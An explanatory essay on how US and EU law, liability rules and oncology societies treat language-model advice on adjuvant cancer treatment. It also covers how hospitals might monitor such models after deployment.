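Under American law, a program may not count as a medical device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Its maker may then never have to show the regulator how often the program is wrong. European law has no such exemption, but it covers only software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. An oncologist who pastes a case summary into a general chatbot may therefore be using a tool that no American or European regulator has assessed for cancer advice.

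### When is treatment advice a device in the United States?

Congress set the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor or gene sequencer.
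2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its current interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that binds neither the agency nor companies. The FDA published it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that industry and the current chairman of the Senate's health committee had criticized. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics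 argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote.

Its examples show where the line falls.

| What the software does | FDA's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer that a pathologist has confirmed | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Uses medical information and offers options |
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by results in clinical studies, and supplies the full study reports | Not a device | The doctor can check the studies |
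| Ranks depression treatments in the same way, without the full reports or the best-matching studies | Device | The doctor cannot check the basis |
| Plans radiotherapy from a patient's CT or MRI scans | Device | Analyses images and gives a specific treatment directive |
| Recommends drugs from a file of genetic variants produced by a sequencer | Device | Analyses a pattern |

For the 62-year-old man with glioblastoma, a summary containing the pathologist's IDH result and the radiologist's description of the scan would meet the first condition, but software meant to read the MRI scan itself would not, even if its advice were good.

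The FDA interprets the third condition as covering options, ranked or unranked, but not a single directive. Under an exception in the 2026 text, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a webinar by FDA staff, gives the example of software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and previous treatment.

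This exception is hard to apply to a language model that answers questions about every kind of patient. Radiotherapy with temozolomide is arguably the only appropriate core treatment for the man with glioblastoma. After surgery for stage III colon cancer, the guideline permits both FOLFOX and CAPOX, so a program that named only CAPOX would fall outside the exception, while one that listed both would meet the third condition. A maker could avoid the problem by always listing the alternatives, but the doctor would then have more to check.

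Congress also allowed the government to bring an exempt program back under the device rules if it finds that the program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device does not qualify for the exemption.

### Can a doctor review the basis of a model's advice?

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software, for which patients, and what information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they developed it, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. Each recommendation the software makes should include the relevant facts about the patient and note any missing information, such as an IDH result. The most important information should come first, so that the detail does not overwhelm the doctor.

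A system that matches a patient's record to a dated guideline and names the branches it followed, as HemaGuide does for blood cancers, could satisfy much of this. It would be harder to do so with a general language model. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals usually cannot see the data such a model was trained on. Its explanation is also newly generated text, which may not reflect how it arrived at the recommendation. In the breast cancer answers that an oncologist checked, correct recommendations often came with wrong reasons, and a doctor reviewing those reasons would learn little about why the model had recommended the treatment.

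The guidance does not mention language models, but it accepts that exempt software may use AI. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because people are more prone to automation bias, or relying too heavily on automated advice, when they have no time to think. Adjuvant treatment usually starts weeks after surgery, so the decision is not urgent in this sense. But a board with 20 patients on its list may have only a few minutes for each, and the guidance does not address time pressure caused by short meetings.

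The larger weakness is that software can meet the condition by what it enables doctors to do, whether or not they do it. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test this with users. In experiments, physicians who had time and sources still accepted wrong advice. A program that gives bad advice for one patient in ten could meet all four conditions and reach hospitals without the FDA seeing that error rate.

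If stricter rules required clearance for every program that looks up a guideline, fewer companies would build tools that show their sources, and doctors might turn to general chatbots instead. This is a reasonable argument for regulating simple look-up tools lightly. It is much weaker for software that proposes a full treatment plan, because the doctor has to repeat most of the reasoning to check the result.

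### Device rules and human oversight in the European Union

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that, under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker's stated purpose largely determines whether software is a medical device. That explainer is based on the official *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) from the MDCG, a group of member state representatives. The guidance is not legally binding.

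Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, and in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. Johner Institute, a consultancy, has long feared that the rule would leave no medical software in the lowest class, and Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that industry has reached nearly the same conclusion. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the device before its maker can sell it. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs and supplies the full study reports can therefore fall outside device regulation in the United States but needs an outside assessment in Europe. There is a good case for putting software that advises on glioblastoma treatment in class III, because the wrong plan can shorten a patient's life.

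The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI-based devices that need such an assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

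These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that launches a product in July 2028 could therefore avoid Article 14 for some time. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one may be the most common change to these products, but it is unclear whether that would count as significant.

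Article 14 may never apply directly to cancer advice. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them. The July regulation made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, but the full Parliament and the member states must still agree to it.

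Since February 2025 the AI Act has required hospitals that use AI of any kind to address their staff's AI literacy. The July regulation softened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures that support it. A course on the limits of language models would probably qualify, but physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken such training and still did worse with flawed advice. A hospital that offered only a course could therefore comply with the law while its physicians remained at risk of being misled.

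### A chatbot and a product in the hospital record

The rules for using a general chatbot are very different from those for a program built into the electronic record, even if both run on the same model. Suppose the man's oncologist pastes his summary into a chatbot and asks for a treatment plan, while at another hospital a program in the electronic record uses the pathology report to generate a proposed plan for the board.

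| | General chatbot | Product built into the record |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Probably exempt while its maker states no medical purpose | Exempt only if it meets all four conditions |
| EU device rules | Probably exempt for the same reason | Class IIa or higher |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Do not cover this use | Apply from 2 August 2028, unless the law changes |
| EU duty to support AI literacy | Applies now | Applies now |
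| Outside assessment of the cancer advice | None | Required in the EU; none in the US if exempt |

The chatbot's legal status depends on how its maker and the hospital present it. If the maker advertised it to oncologists for choosing treatment, it would have a medical purpose. A hospital that set up the chatbot as its own adjuvant treatment adviser could also take on a maker's duties, because Article 25 of the AI Act treats anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its provider. The Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

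Many American doctors use OpenEvidence, which falls between the two. It is a separate website or app, but its makers built it for clinicians. One of its executives says in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) that nearly 65% of US physicians use it, with about 2 million queries a day. She says it fails mainly by retrieving the wrong sources when a question is badly framed. A doctor who checked only that the sources were real would not notice this.

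### What the cancer societies ask

ESMO, the European oncology society, published *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* in October 2025. Twenty experts reviewed the literature and reached agreement through a Delphi process, in which a panel votes on statements over several rounds. They sorted applications into tools for patients, tools for health professionals and systems that run in the background of an institution.

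A language model that advises a tumour board is a tool for professionals, while software that extracts HER2 results from pathology reports could be a background system. ESMO asks for systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring for both. Background systems need these checks because the 54-year-old woman's breast cancer treatment could go wrong through one that no doctor had knowingly consulted. Tools for patients should complement professional advice and be part of supervised care.

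ESMO also warns against unsupervised or unvalidated use. Many oncologists may not realise that, taken literally, this covers a chatbot that has not been validated for adjuvant treatment, even if a doctor carefully checks its plan.

In 2024, ESMO's American counterpart, ASCO, set out six principles for AI: transparency, informed stakeholders, equity and fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and human-centred use. These cover AI in general and are too broad to guide a doctor when a model's advice differs from a tumour board's. Guidance from ESMO and ASCO is not law, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful oncologist does.

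### Who answers for a wrong plan?

No court seems to have decided a case in which an oncologist followed, or rejected, a language model's advice on cancer treatment, so ordinary negligence law is the best guide for now. In broad terms, a doctor is liable if her care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and this caused the patient harm.

If the man's radiation oncologist accepts the model's 15 sessions and a competent colleague would have given 30, the model's advice is unlikely to excuse her. If she rejects correct advice, she is still judged on whether her own plan was reasonable. Declining the electric-field device, which the American guideline recommends only conditionally, should be defensible. Ignoring a correct warning that the summary omitted residual tumour would be much harder to defend, especially if the hospital had kept the model's answer. Courts do not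 yet expect doctors to consult models, but they might as models improve.

Causation is particularly hard to prove in lawsuits over omitted adjuvant treatment. Suppose chemotherapy lowers the risk of recurrence after surgery for stage II colon cancer from 15% to 12%, and a doctor negligently omits it. Of every 15 patients who relapse without chemotherapy, 3 would have avoided relapse with it, so the chance that the omission caused any one patient's relapse is 20%. Claimants must usually show that negligence more probably than not caused the harm, although some American states also compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. When a patient develops numb hands after unnecessary oxaliplatin, the harm is much easier to trace to the drug. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore do less to prevent undertreatment than overtreatment, even though undertreatment can be more dangerous.

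Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own failures, such as installing a tool without testing it or giving reviewers no access to the original records. The developer's liability is the least settled. At the November 2026 panel that Gallagher reports, Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology said a recent contract with Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor, and he expected such terms to shift risk to practices and doctors. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology accepts responsibility for any order with her name on it, but compared software makers' liability to the "wild, wild west".

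Such a contract does not bind the patient, who never signed it. It mainly affects whether the practice can recover its losses from the vendor. In the United States, an injured patient who sued the vendor directly might first have to persuade a court that software is a product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it does not treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not defective. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's treatment plan is more like software or more like a newspaper column.

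The American exemption assumes that the doctor will judge the advice for herself, and a contract like Bilbrey's leaves her practice with the risk if she judges badly. The developer knows most about the model's errors, but the exemption and the contract together could leave it with neither a duty to report them to the FDA before sale nor a contractual obligation to pay for the harm they cause.

### What should the patient know?

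Becker's Hospital Review reports a survey of 204 American oncologists, published in *JAMA Network Open* in March 2024. About nine in ten held developers responsible for legal problems arising from AI, while just under half thought physicians shared that responsibility. Most also said that oncologists must be able to explain an AI model used in clinical decisions (84.8%) and that patients should consent to its use (81.4%).

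The oncologists answered the survey between November 2022 and July 2023. ChatGPT was released two weeks after the survey opened, so many of them were probably thinking of models that predict a single outcome. Their views may have changed since.

36.8% of respondents said that if an AI model chose a different regimen from their own, they would present both and let the patient decide. This was the most common answer, and it is right for some disagreements, such as whether to add oxaliplatin for stage II colon cancer. But the man with glioblastoma should not have to choose between 30 sessions and a 15-session course that the model recommended by mistake. Before offering a choice, his doctor has to find out whether both courses are reasonable or one is an error.

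Patients must always consent to treatment, but it is less clear whether they must also agree to the use of AI in planning it. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but the duty covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not medical devices in general. The clinicians on Gallagher's panel ask permission before they let AI record a consultation, and Blakely has had only one refusal. Patients who agree to a recording tool may still not know that a model may also influence their treatment plan.

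A patient who learns of the model's role could ask whether the doctor had reached the same plan without it. Asking patients to consent to each search would be impractical, and a signature would not make the advice safer. A sensible minimum is to tell patients that the board uses such a tool, and to tell them if it changed their plan.

### Monitoring after deployment

A validated system can become less reliable, for example if the vendor updates the model without telling the hospital or doctors start pasting in longer records. Hospitals have traditionally monitored each AI tool separately, because each was trained for one task and tended to get worse as patients began to differ from those in its training data. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this approach suits language models poorly, since one model may do dozens of jobs and was not trained on a defined group of patients for any of them.

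One proposal is to monitor a model's capabilities, such as summarising, extracting facts or supporting decisions, rather than each task separately. For example, a hospital might use one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for staff to see a pattern in any one of them. By combining the reports from all three tasks, the hospital would find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and could then shorten the input for all three.

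Combining results across tasks makes it easier to distinguish a real rise in omissions from chance. Suppose staff check 300 outputs a month from each of three tasks, and the rate of important omissions rises from 1% to 2%. Each task would then show about six omissions a month instead of three, but six or more would occur by chance in about 8% of months when the rate was still 1%. Together the tasks would show about 18 instead of nine, and 18 or more would occur by chance in only about 0.5% of such months.

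Pooling can also hide a problem. If a model starts to miss HER2 addenda in breast cancer summaries, thousands of unaffected discharge letters could mask the error. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight, and adjuvant advice is surely one of those uses. They propose a framework with a worked illustration but have not tested it in a hospital.

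Nobody can read every output, so one proposal is to have a second language model screen the outputs and pass suspicious ones to people. That model needs validation too, since language models used as graders can pass answers that people would reject. European hospitals that want to check for bias may also need data on ethnicity, which privacy law protects. The July regulation lets them process such data for these checks in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

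Monitoring achieves little unless someone is responsible for finding the cause of a problem and fixing it. Kellogg and colleagues want hospital leaders to name that person. They also advise central monitoring, because a breast cancer clinic and a brain tumour clinic might each dismiss a few odd summaries that come from the same fault.

None of this covers an oncologist who uses a general chatbot on her phone. Her hospital cannot monitor prompts it never sees, and no device rule requires the chatbot's maker to track its cancer advice. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding staff who report such private uses and turning the good uses into official tools. They also want hospitals to require staff to practice important tasks regularly without AI. Otherwise, a hospital may find it hard to switch off a model when monitoring shows it has become unsafe.
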